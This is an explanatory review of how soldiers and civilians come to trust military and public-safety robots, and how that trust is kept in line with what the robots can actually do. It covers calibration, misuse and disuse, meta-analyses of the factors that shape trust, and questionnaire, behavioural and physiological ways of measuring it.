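# Trust between soldiers, civilians and autonomous robots: how it forms, how it is measured and how it is kept appropriate

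## What does it mean to trust a robot the right amount?

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, treats trust in robots as a question of how far people rely on a machine they cannot fully watch or understand, and whether that reliance is justified. Soldiers use ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles) to carry supplies, look for mines, evacuate the wounded and fire weapons, and Ukrainian forces now do so on a large scale. Civilians meet robots that guard buildings, assist the police or search rubble for survivors. A person may drive over a mine because they relied too much on a robot that missed it, or walk a dangerous road because they relied too little on a robot that could have gone instead.

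The main ideas predate these robots and came from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combined that research with work on trust between people, and much of the later work on robots starts from its definitions. The evidence behind its framework came largely from pilots, plant operators and laboratory volunteers, so applying it to soldiers under fire needs separate evidence. There is little such evidence, because most experiments on trust in robots have used students or online volunteers, and most records of robots in war contain no measure of trust.

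### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and compliance

Trust in a robot is the attitude that it will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition adapts Lee and See's, which covers any agent, human or machine. Both conditions are necessary. A soldier who can inspect every metre of road in person does not need to trust a mine-detecting robot, and a spectator's opinion of the robot is not trust, because the spectator has nothing at stake.

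Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See preferred to call it an attitude because they drew on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all affect behaviour after the attitude has formed, so an observer who infers trust from behaviour alone may mistake a busy soldier for a distrustful one.

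Some philosophers would not call this trust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) sets out the view that a machine can disappoint people but cannot betray them, and that someone who ignores the robot's perspective is merely treating it as a dependable tool. This objection has some force for a remotely driven cart, but less for a robot whose users believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has intentions. The engineering literature has settled on a broader use of "trust" that includes trust in machines.

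Trustworthiness is how far the robot in fact deserves trust for a given task and setting. It is a property of the robot, whereas trust is a state of the person. Reliance is the act of letting the robot do something or of accepting its advice. Compliance is doing what a robot asks or orders, with or without trusting it. (Researchers who study alarms use the last two words more narrowly. For them compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent.)

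Each of the four can occur without the others. Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, an example of trustworthiness without trust. Another of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew still trusted an automated navigation system after it malfunctioned and did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

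Trust without reliance can be ordinary. A soldier may think highly of a supply robot and still carry the ammunition by hand because loading the robot would take longer than the walk. The reverse is more serious. A wounded soldier whom no medic can reach may lie down on an evacuation robot while doubting that it will reach its destination. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls the extreme case "reliance without trust".

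People may also comply with a robot without trusting it. A driver may turn back at a guard robot's order because the robot could be armed or because police officers are standing behind it. Trust does not guarantee compliance, either. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when trust went together with compliance among European citizens, but compliance was poor in Singapore despite general trust in the government. This comparison concerns governments, not robots, but it is a reason not to assume that people who obey a robot trust it.

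### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the robot's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot it on a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal. Over-trust, meaning more trust than the robot warrants, is above the diagonal, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is below it.

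Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the robot's ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in ability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function, component or moment rather than to the robot as a whole. A soldier whose trust has functional specificity can trust a robot's driving but doubt its mine detector. If trust has temporal specificity, it changes with the robot's ability over time or as the surroundings change.

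An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. A robot finds 95% of the mines on dry roads and 60% on wet ones. Half the roads are wet, and mines are equally common on both kinds, so the robot finds 77.5% of the mines overall. A soldier who always expects 77.5% is right on average, but trusts the robot 17.5 percentage points too little on dry roads and 17.5 points too much on wet ones. An evaluator who checks only the average would miss both errors because they cancel out.

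What the mistake costs depends on the alternative. Suppose that engineers with hand-held detectors find 80% of the mines on any road. The soldier compares 77.5% with 80% and always sends the engineers, even along dry roads where the robot would have found more. If the engineers find only 70%, the soldier always sends the robot, even along wet roads where the engineers would have found more. A second soldier, who expects 95% in the dry and 60% in the wet, switches between the two:

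| Mines the engineers find | Mines found with flat trust of 77.5% | Mines found with trust that follows the weather |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% (always engineers) | 87.5% |
| 70% | 77.5% (always robot) | 82.5% |

These calculations leave out the danger to the engineers, which might justify sending the robot even where it finds fewer mines. But they show that the same flat estimate can lead to too little or too much use of the robot, depending on the alternatives.

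The average is fragile as well. If the rains come and nine roads in ten are wet, the robot finds 63.5% of the mines overall, and an expectation of 77.5% is no longer right even on average, although nothing about the robot has changed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) accordingly asks whether trust and reliance follow a system's capability under the conditions that users actually meet, and not whether their overall trust is high or low. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.)

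A soldier can have good resolution and still be poorly calibrated. A third soldier, who expects the robot to succeed 75% of the time in the dry and 40% in the wet, has the 35-point difference right, but both estimates are 20 points too low. This soldier needs to see the robot succeed, while the soldier with the flat estimate needs to learn that the robot does worse in rain.

Trust can also match a robot's performance by accident. Someone might correctly expect 95% on dry roads because the robot looks sturdy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on sturdy looks would not fall if a faulty update halved the detector's performance. To test whether trust is warranted, experimenters usually vary how trustworthy the system is and check whether people's reliance changes with it.

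### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and named the usual results of over-trust and under-trust "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine properly or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using a machine that could help. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for its effects on the people who work with the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so blaming the operator is often premature.

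Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say designers often forget how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose that one stretch of road in a hundred holds a mine, and that a detector gives an alarm on 95% of the mined stretches and 5% of the clear ones. Out of 10,000 stretches, it gives an alarm on 95 of the 100 that are mined and 495 of the 9,900 that are clear, so only about one alarm in six is real. A driver who has stopped for five false alarms may well switch the detector off, even though it meets its specification.

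Over-trust and under-trust, however, are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are behaviours. The wounded soldier on the evacuation robot shows how far attitude and behaviour can diverge. Raees and Papangelis therefore treat appropriate reliance separately, defining it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A person who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system will score well without having this ability. All 22 experiments they reviewed concerned decisions made with AI advice, and 20 used novices, so the findings provide little direct evidence about trained crews and vehicles.

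In war, trusting a robot too little can endanger soldiers, because a soldier who leaves a good supply robot behind may have to cross the same ground on foot. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) attributes reduced efficiency to under-trust and compromised safety to over-trust. That rule is reasonable for a warehouse, but it omits the danger that under-trust can create in war.

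### Remote operation and autonomy

In remote operation, a person controls a robot from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link. An autonomous robot's software chooses at least some of its actions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum, on which a machine may direct more or less of its own movement, sensing and use of weapons.

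A robot's autonomy can be described on more than one scale. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study of military uses of AI, uses three from the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. The first is the relation between human and machine. A person may be "in" the decision loop, where the machine waits for approval, "on" it, where the person watches and can step in, or "out of" it. The second is the machine's sophistication, and the third is the function it performs by itself. A single robot can therefore steer itself around craters while a soldier aims and fires its gun, so the vehicle as a whole can't be classed as simply autonomous or not.

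The right level of trust can also change during a mission. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams agree beforehand which tasks a robot may do alone and when a person must take over. In their example, a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help escaping. Choosing between continuing to watch and helping is a value judgement, and they would have the robot pass that decision to a human teammate.

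The distinction between remote operation and autonomy matters for trust mainly because it changes who or what makes the mistakes. When a robot is operated remotely, a wrong turn is usually due to the operator or to a picture that arrived late. When it is autonomous, the mistake is more likely to come from the software, and knowing the operator well does little to help a person judge the software.

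### What a person may be trusting

"The robot" is thus shorthand for several things that can fail separately, of which the machine itself is the most visible. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy in which ground robots in the field went 6 to 20 hours between failures. The robots got stuck, lost power or lost contact, and their sensors and controllers broke down. The figures are two decades old and should not be applied to current machines, but the list of faults is still useful.

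The software is harder to judge from outside. An update can change a robot's behaviour overnight while the vehicle looks the same, so experience with last month's version may mislead. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals in the control link among the difficulties that military conditions add. Trusting a robot also involves trusting its operator, who may be careless, exhausted or hostile, and the institution that sent it. Webb and Hunt point out that people who have never seen a particular model may carry over their trust from earlier dealings with the fire service or the branch of the military that provides it.

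Lee and See treat these as levels of detail, from general trust in institutions to trust in one mode of one controller. In research on people, they found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. How much a villager trusts the army is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust its robot. People can judge the components of a machine separately when they have the information to distinguish them. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Those operators had displays that distinguished the controllers, which someone watching a robot come down the street does not have.

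Trust depends on the kind of information a person has, as well as on what that information describes. Lee and See divide this information into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits). Ososky and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intention, and note that a person can have either without the other. The two can differ widely for armed robots. A civilian may be certain that a robot can hit what it aims at, and fear the robot because of that accuracy.

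### The positions people occupy

What a person can learn about a robot depends on their role. Scholtz (2003) argued in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* that people at different levels of interaction need different information. At the time, robotics experts were designing most interfaces for other experts. Five roles cover most encounters with robots in war and public safety.

| Position | What the person can usually see | What the person can usually control |
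|---|---|---|
| Operator | Camera pictures, maps and warnings, as far as the link carries them | The robot's route and task, and sometimes its weapons |
| Teammate | The robot's body and movements, but seldom its data | Their own distance from it, and requests to the operator |
| Passenger or casualty | Little beyond the immediate surroundings | Almost nothing once aboard |
| Bystander | The outside of the robot, but seldom who controls it | Whether to approach, obey or leave |
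| Opponent | The outside of the robot, often only briefly | Whether to hide, attack, jam the link or try to surrender |

A remote operator has the most information and is often in the safest place. A casualty bears the whole risk with hardly any information, so casualties and teammates must rely on the operator's judgement of the robot. Lee and See call this "meta trust", the trust that another person's trust in the machine is appropriate. If the operator uses the flat 77.5% estimate from the wet-road example, everyone in the vehicles behind makes the same error.

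The definition of trust fits opponents least well, because the robot is there to defeat their goals. A soldier who wants to surrender to a robot still needs a narrow form of trust, the expectation that it, or someone watching through it, will recognise the gesture and hold fire. Opponents can also deliberately make the robot less trustworthy. For example, a communications link that worked all week may fail because an enemy has started to jam it, and a soldier who blames bad luck will misjudge when it is likely to fail again.

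### Why the aim is appropriate trust

Lee and See first advise designers to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, although manufacturers and commanders who have paid for robots have an interest in people trusting the robots more. Ososky and colleagues made the same case for soldiers and robots in 2013. More recently, *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues against efforts that aim only to raise trust, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends "matching rather than maximizing" in the design of physical robots.

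The wet-road robot shows what is wrong with a campaign for more trust. If a confident briefing raises the soldier's estimate from 77.5% to 90% on all roads, the error shrinks to 5 points on dry roads but grows to 30 on wet roads, where the robot misses more mines. The average size of the error is still 17.5 points, as it would be for any single estimate between 60% and 95%. The soldier instead needs a reason to expect different performance in different weather. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes reducing over-trust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and under-trust by demonstrating what it can do.

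People can trust an imperfect robot the right amount. Ososky and colleagues argue that a robot needs to be predictable more than it needs to be free of faults, and that a robot that does a task poorly may still do it better than a person. In bomb disposal, they say, a soldier might always choose the robot, however confident the soldier is in their own skill, because the risk to a person is so great. On a patrol among civilians, the soldier might take the lead instead. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes serve better than a superior one whose workings people cannot understand.

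How much trust a task needs differs from how much the robot deserves. Webb and Hunt use "satisficing" trust to mean trust that is good enough for the task at hand, and they stress that the level needed varies with the situation. The idea is useful, but it could be misread as permission to talk people into whatever trust the mission requires. If a mission needs a detector that finds 90% of the mines, and the detector finds fewer than that on a wet road, no honest briefing can justify the trust the mission needs. Webb and Hunt note that a team can also lower the trust it needs by giving a person more control or assigning the task to someone else.

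Critics of calibration include Benk and Sokol (2026), who argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that it suits well-defined problems better than open-ended ones. Finding mines is among the best-defined military problems, since each mine is either there or not. Even so, the soldier on the wet road can trust the detector the right amount only if someone has tested it in the rain and passed on the result.

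## What makes people trust a robot?

The soldier on the wet road could use test results to judge how far to trust the detector. But people who meet a robot have rarely seen any, so they judge it by what they have watched it do, how it looks and what they expect of machines in general. Researchers usually sort these influences by whether they come from the robot, the person or the setting. Attempts to rank the three still rely heavily on a 2011 study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory.

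### The 2011 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis converts the results of separate studies to a common scale and averages them. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten of these supplied 69 correlations, and 11 supplied 47 experimental comparisons.

The correlations averaged r = 0.26. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0.26, about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on some factor would also be in the top half for trust, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Correlation does not establish cause, since people who already trust a robot may also rate its reliability more generously.

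The average effect across the experiments was d = 0.71, where d is the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). With an effect this size, a random person from the higher-trust group would trust the robot more than a random person from the other group about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

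| Source of influence | Correlation r (studies) | Experimental d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Setting | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Performance ranked highest on both measures, perhaps because trust is about whether the robot will help a person reach a goal, and its record of success bears on that more directly than its shape or the person's temperament. But the experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, which agreed closely (0.71 and 0.74). The figure for the person also comes from two studies, but one found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, because so few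 researchers had studied them. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), the Army's edition of the study, they noted that military research often concentrated on the robot's engineering and neglected the needs and expectations of the people who would work with it.

The ranking also depends on how much each factor varied in the studies. An experimenter can make a robot fail half the time, but cannot give a student ten years' experience as a combat engineer. When participants have similar backgrounds, experience will seem to matter little even if it matters a great deal in an army. The correlations between performance and trust also differed widely across the five studies. Sampling error, the random variation that comes from testing limited numbers of people, explained only about 3% of this spread, so the effect of performance probably varies with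 the robot and the task.

### Later meta-analyses

Hancock updated the analysis with other colleagues in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021. The update kept the three groups but found individual factors with a significant influence in each, including the human one. According to the summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the robot still mattered more than the person, and the significant human factors now included satisfaction with the interaction. This somewhat weakens the case for personal traits, because people are likely to be more satisfied with a robot that works. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a review from March 2026, still uses the older ranking of robot, environment and person, in decreasing order of importance.

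In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) covered research from 2011 to mid-2020. They screened 5,309 abstracts and found 21 usable studies, which gave 36 effects. The average effect was 0.36 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, or 0.33 without four extreme results. With all the results included, they estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.74 and 1.45, so a feature designed to increase trust could reduce it.

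The team mainly wanted to know what makes the person vulnerable. The average effect was 0.49 where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, 0.26 where the robot asked for personal information, 0.26 in games with money at stake, and 0.13 near a large, heavy robot. Only the first differed clearly from zero, but the four did not differ reliably from one another (p = 0.53, meaning gaps this large would arise by chance about half the time if all four effects were equal). The figure for large robots is the most relevant to military vehicles, but it is also among the least well supported. It rests on three effects, and two of the extreme results the team removed were strongly negative results from this group.

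McKenna and colleagues concluded that developers should concentrate on performance. That may be good advice, but their data support it less than they seem to. Several experiments in the 0.49 group changed the robot's voice, gaze or conversation but not its competence. In one, a robot that made vulnerable comments during a game earned more trust than one that made neutral comments, with an effect of 0.81. Perhaps people who cannot tell how competent a robot is base their trust on its manner instead.

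### Differences between people

Some people are generally more trusting than others, even before they know anything about a particular robot. Broad personality traits have not reliably predicted who these people are. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, cite one study in which extraverts trusted robots more and another that failed to reproduce the result. They expected attitudes to technology to predict trust better than general personality. Experience also seems to matter. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) cites evidence that people who have had more contact with robots trust them more. This could be because contact reassures people, or because people who like robots seek them out.

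Some people also expect machines never to err, an outlook psychologists call the "perfect automation schema". The questionnaire for it separately measures high expectations of automation and all-or-none belief, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is no good. A person can score high on one and low on the other. For example, two drivers might both expect a mine detector to do very well, but only the one with a strong all-or-none belief might stop using it after a miss.

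A person's mental model of a robot, their working idea of what it is and how it operates, may affect which of these attitudes matter. Someone who sees the robot as an advanced tool will ask whether it works reliably, while someone who sees it as a teammate may also ask whether it has good judgement and will support them.

### Trust in the Danger Zone

Lin and colleagues tested these ideas with 118 psychology students at a US university. Each student played a soldier who travels ahead of a motorcade with a robot and looks for threats. The simulated route had 24 stops, with varying numbers of broken windows, suspicious objects and angry people. The students never saw the robot, but after about 20 seconds at each stop it sent a text message that classed the scene as safe or threatening and gave a reason.

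For half the students, the reasons were physical, such as traces of chemicals or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray. For the other half, they were psychological, such as signs of stress in a voice or a face. The researchers expected physical reasons to make the robot seem like a tool and psychological ones to make it seem like a teammate. The robot's verdict usually matched how the scene looked. It called seven of the eight calmest scenes safe and seven of the eight most dangerous-looking ones threatening.

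Students rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each verdict and their willingness to act on the robot's recommendation. Trust averaged about 4 when the verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not. The type of reason made no overall difference. Students did trust the physical evidence more when the robot reported a threat in a calm scene, but only one scene was of this kind. The framing may also have been too weak to test the idea properly, since the two groups gave similar average answers (3.24 and 2.81 on a five-point scale) when asked how far the robot was making psychological judgements.

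Attitudes were more strongly related to trust than the 2011 averages would suggest. Students with stronger all-or-none beliefs trusted the robot less (r = −0.27), as did those who disliked the idea of interacting with robots (−0.29). High expectations were almost unrelated to trust (−0.07). A general intention to rely on robot partners predicted trust well when the robot gave psychological reasons (0.44) but hardly at all when it gave physical ones (0.07), so the effect of a person's general willingness to trust robots may depend on what kind of judgement the robot is making. Some of these correlations may be inflated, because the same students completed the attitude questionnaires and the trust ratings in one session.

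Lin and colleagues regarded the students' use of the scenery as broadly rational. They have a point, because warnings are less reliable where threats are rare, as with the mine detector's false alarms. Suppose a robot detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe places. If 4% of quiet streets and half of run-down streets hide a threat, about 27% of its warnings are correct in the quiet streets, compared with 90% in the run-down ones.

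A careful soldier might doubt a robot's warning and still act on it, because even a 27% chance of an ambush is ample reason to stop a motorcade. A robot with X-ray sensors is also most useful where the street looks harmless. But the students' average ratings for confidence and willingness to act were similar, at 3.51 and 3.44, and the gap between them did not vary reliably with the scene. This may be partly because no lives depended on their answers.

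### Appearance and voice

Appearance affects trust before the robot has done anything. In *What Makes People Use Social Robots?* (2025), an online study with 236 participants, first impressions of a robot's warmth and competence predicted how trustworthy people thought it was. Human-like features can raise trust, though *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that too much human likeness can cause discomfort or distraction. A well-known version of this idea is the "uncanny valley", in which people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but recoil from those that look almost human. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, calls earlier findings on the effect inconclusive.

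Whether people trust a robot depends largely on what they are trusting it to do. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, separated social trust from trust in competence. A face may make a robot better company, but across 20 studies they found tentative evidence that human-like attributes lower children's trust in a robot's competence.

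The evidence on voice is thin. McKenna and colleagues include a driving simulation in which a small humanoid robot with social behaviour gained far more trust than a voice alone (1.34), but only 11 people took part. In a drone experiment, adding a voice of the operator's own gender made no difference to trust for 14 men and a small difference for 12 women (0.30).

Almost all this research concerns robots built for conversation. A tracked supply vehicle has no face, and its size may matter more to trust, since McKenna and colleagues cite survey evidence that people see large robots as a greater physical threat.

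### Raising trust and making it accurate

In nearly all of these studies, a positive result means more trust, whether or not the robot deserved it. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had measured trust almost exclusively by asking people about it once, after a particular interaction, and called for comparing people's perceptions with robots' real capabilities. Without such comparisons, researchers who find a large increase in trust may miss that people are judging the robot poorly.

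In a hypothetical experiment, one group watches a mine detector that finds 95% of the mines, and another watches one that finds 60%. Afterwards, the first group expects its detector to find 81% on average, and the second expects 74%. If estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size (d) is 0.7, about the same as the 2011 figure for performance. But the groups' trust differs by only 7 points, while the detectors differ by 35. If each group's average estimate had matched its detector's actual rate, with the same spread, d would have been 3.5.

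If the worse detector also has a friendly voice that raises expectations by 5 points (a d of 0.5, close to the 2011 figure for attributes), the second group will expect 79%. People will then expect almost the same performance from both detectors, although the voice does not improve detection. In a meta-analysis, both the voice and the better detector would count as things that build trust.

Practical advice from this literature therefore needs care. Hancock and colleagues recommended training that "encourages trust in specific robots", which would help if soldiers were leaving a good robot unused but do harm if the robot was bad. Lin and colleagues suggested selecting operators with moderate scores on some of the attitude questionnaires, to screen out people who lean strongly towards over-trust or under-trust. But the students in their experiment never learned whether the robot was right,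 and the researchers had no objective standard for how much trust it deserved, so the results can't show whether the moderate scorers judged it any better than the rest.

Newer studies still lack an agreed definition of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) covers 34 articles, of which ten did not define trust and only seven used an established tool to assess it.

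## How is trust measured, and how can miscalibration be detected?

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, by watching what they do with the machine, or by recording changes in their bodies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures into these three groups, as do later reviews. An evaluator can detect miscalibration only by comparing these measures with how well the machine performs. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from students and online volunteers. The US Army has begun to develop a questionnaire for soldiers who use AI weapons, but the early results are discouraging.

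### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Jian scale, published in 2000 and based on work that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) reported to the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all 12.

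Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the survey skews towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The bias matters less when researchers use the survey to compare two robots than when they conclude from a score of 5 out of 7 that people trust a robot highly.

The scale's development is another weakness. Its developers tested single words and later turned them into statements. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction (HRI), found no account of how the developers did this or whether they tested the finished statements. The scale meets six of the database's 13 guidelines.

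Combining trust and distrust in one score also loses information. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 Jian questionnaires from six US Army Research Laboratory experiments in which people worked with a software agent to find targets from a simulated vehicle. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found that the distrust statements formed a separate group. "I am familiar with the system" fitted poorly with the other trust statements, perhaps because people can be familiar with a system that works badly.

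The team then scored trust and distrust separately in an experiment with 20 participants. Trust scores were related to the agent's perceived reliability in all four trials, but distrust scores were related to it in only one. A soldier who is confident in an armed robot's aim but wary of what it might shoot at could therefore get the same middling combined score as a soldier with no opinion of it.

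Repeating the questionnaire can make the answers less reliable. Some participants in the six experiments had to complete it more than a dozen times. Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed forms that had the same answer to every statement, contained contradictory answers or were finished in under six seconds.

Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) specifically to measure trust in robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "function successfully", "protect people" or "know the difference between friend and foe". The full version has 40 items and the short one 14. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), Schaefer's paper meets only four of the 13 guidelines and clearly identifies only 11 of the 14 short items.

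Because the answers are percentages, an evaluator can compare a soldier's expectation that a robot will function successfully 90% of the time with the robot's record. An average of 70% across all the items can't be checked this way, because the full scale also includes whether the robot will be "friendly" and "lifelike", so the average doesn't predict anything the robot does.

Unlike either of these scales, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust gives separate scores for trust in a robot's ability and trust in its intentions. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes its development. People rate how well 20 words or short phrases describe the robot, and can also mark a word as "Does Not Fit". *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20. "Predictable" and "skilled"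 belong to performance trust, while "principled", "sincere" and "kind" belong to moral trust.

The two kinds of trust are often correlated. Malle and Ullman report that correlations among the scale's five subscales are often above 0.50, and that people's answers usually form at most two groups. They also found that the subscales can respond differently to the same information. For example, learning that an agent was kind changed ratings of its benevolence more than any other ratings. But participants in the validation studies read descriptions of robots' behaviour, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) warns that a scale validated this way may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot.

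People also disagree about whether moral words apply to robots. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) showed 78 online volunteers a written scenario in which a robot takes a wrong turn and then, during a fire, leads them away from an exit sign. Those who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics on an earlier version of Malle and Ullman's scale marked 34% of the items as not applicable to robots in general. Almost half marked "principled" this way. No one marked any item on Schaefer's scale as not applicable to robots in general.

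Some volunteers strongly agreed that the robot was "genuine" because they could not see how a robot could be disingenuous. Their answers raised its trust score, although they had expressed no confidence in it. In a second experiment with 126 people, items that many considered inapplicable received more "neither disagree nor agree" answers on the scales that offered this option, and more 0% answers on Schaefer's scale. Researchers would normally interpret the first answer as neutral trust and the second as no trust. Average scores hardly changed when the team removed the "not applicable" options, so the problem is mainly in interpreting the scores.

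A single question may work better when the task is clear. Malle and Ullman accept that "Do you trust X to do Y?" can be enough if the researcher specifies Y properly. For the mine detector, Y could be "find mines on a wet road". Such a narrow question can reveal the specificity of trust, which an overall score hides.

### Behaviour

Questionnaires interrupt the task, and people often complete them afterwards from memory. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes them as too intrusive for applied settings and recommends observing behaviour instead. The usual signs of how much people trust a machine are whether they accept its advice, hesitate before acting on it, check the machine's work, or take over control.

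| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | Trust | The person has no time to consider anything else |
| Taking over control | Distrust | The person has correctly seen that the machine cannot cope |
| Checking the machine's work | Distrust | Orders require a check every time |
| Responding slowly | Distrust | The decision is hard, or the person is tired |

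*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can decide to rely on a machine whether their opinion of it is high or low. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* covers attempts to predict trust over time and treats reliance as a proxy for trust. Trust and reliance generally rise together, but how closely they are linked varies with workload, risk and surroundings.

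People's reported trust in a machine sometimes does not match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. It also cites one by Schmitt and colleagues, in which chatbot users' reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers named the result the "trust reliance paradox". Other studies have found a strong relationship between the two. Because the findings are mixed, researchers cannot assume that either measure can replace the other.

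Counting how often people accept advice also does not show whether they were right to accept it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability led people to accept more of its recommendations, while trust based on transparency led them to reject more of the wrong ones. Counting only acceptances would have favored reliability-based trust, although transparency-based trust improved performance on the task.

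### Signals from the body

Sensors might track trust from moment to moment without questioning anyone. Researchers have tried measuring gaze, heart rate, sweating and brain activity. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites evidence that skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, falls as trust in automation grows. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that recorded brain, skin, breathing and eye activity in 50 people during a trust game.

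None of these signals is specific to trust. A soldier's heart also speeds up on a steep hill or under fire. An operator may stare at a robot's video feed because they distrust the robot, or because they are looking for the enemy.

Blood flow in the brain is a more direct but still ambiguous sign of what someone is thinking about. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a cap that shines infrared light through the scalp and detects changes in oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood near the surface of the brain. Eloy and colleagues used fNIRS with 38 students in an experiment funded by the US Army Research Office.

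The students worked in 19 pairs, each with a scripted agent presented as an AI teammate. They studied past crime records from Denver and placed pins on a map to mark where resources might prevent crimes, earning a bonus for good choices. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which either student could move. The researchers varied how reliable the agent was, and whether it explained its choices and gave its level of certainty.

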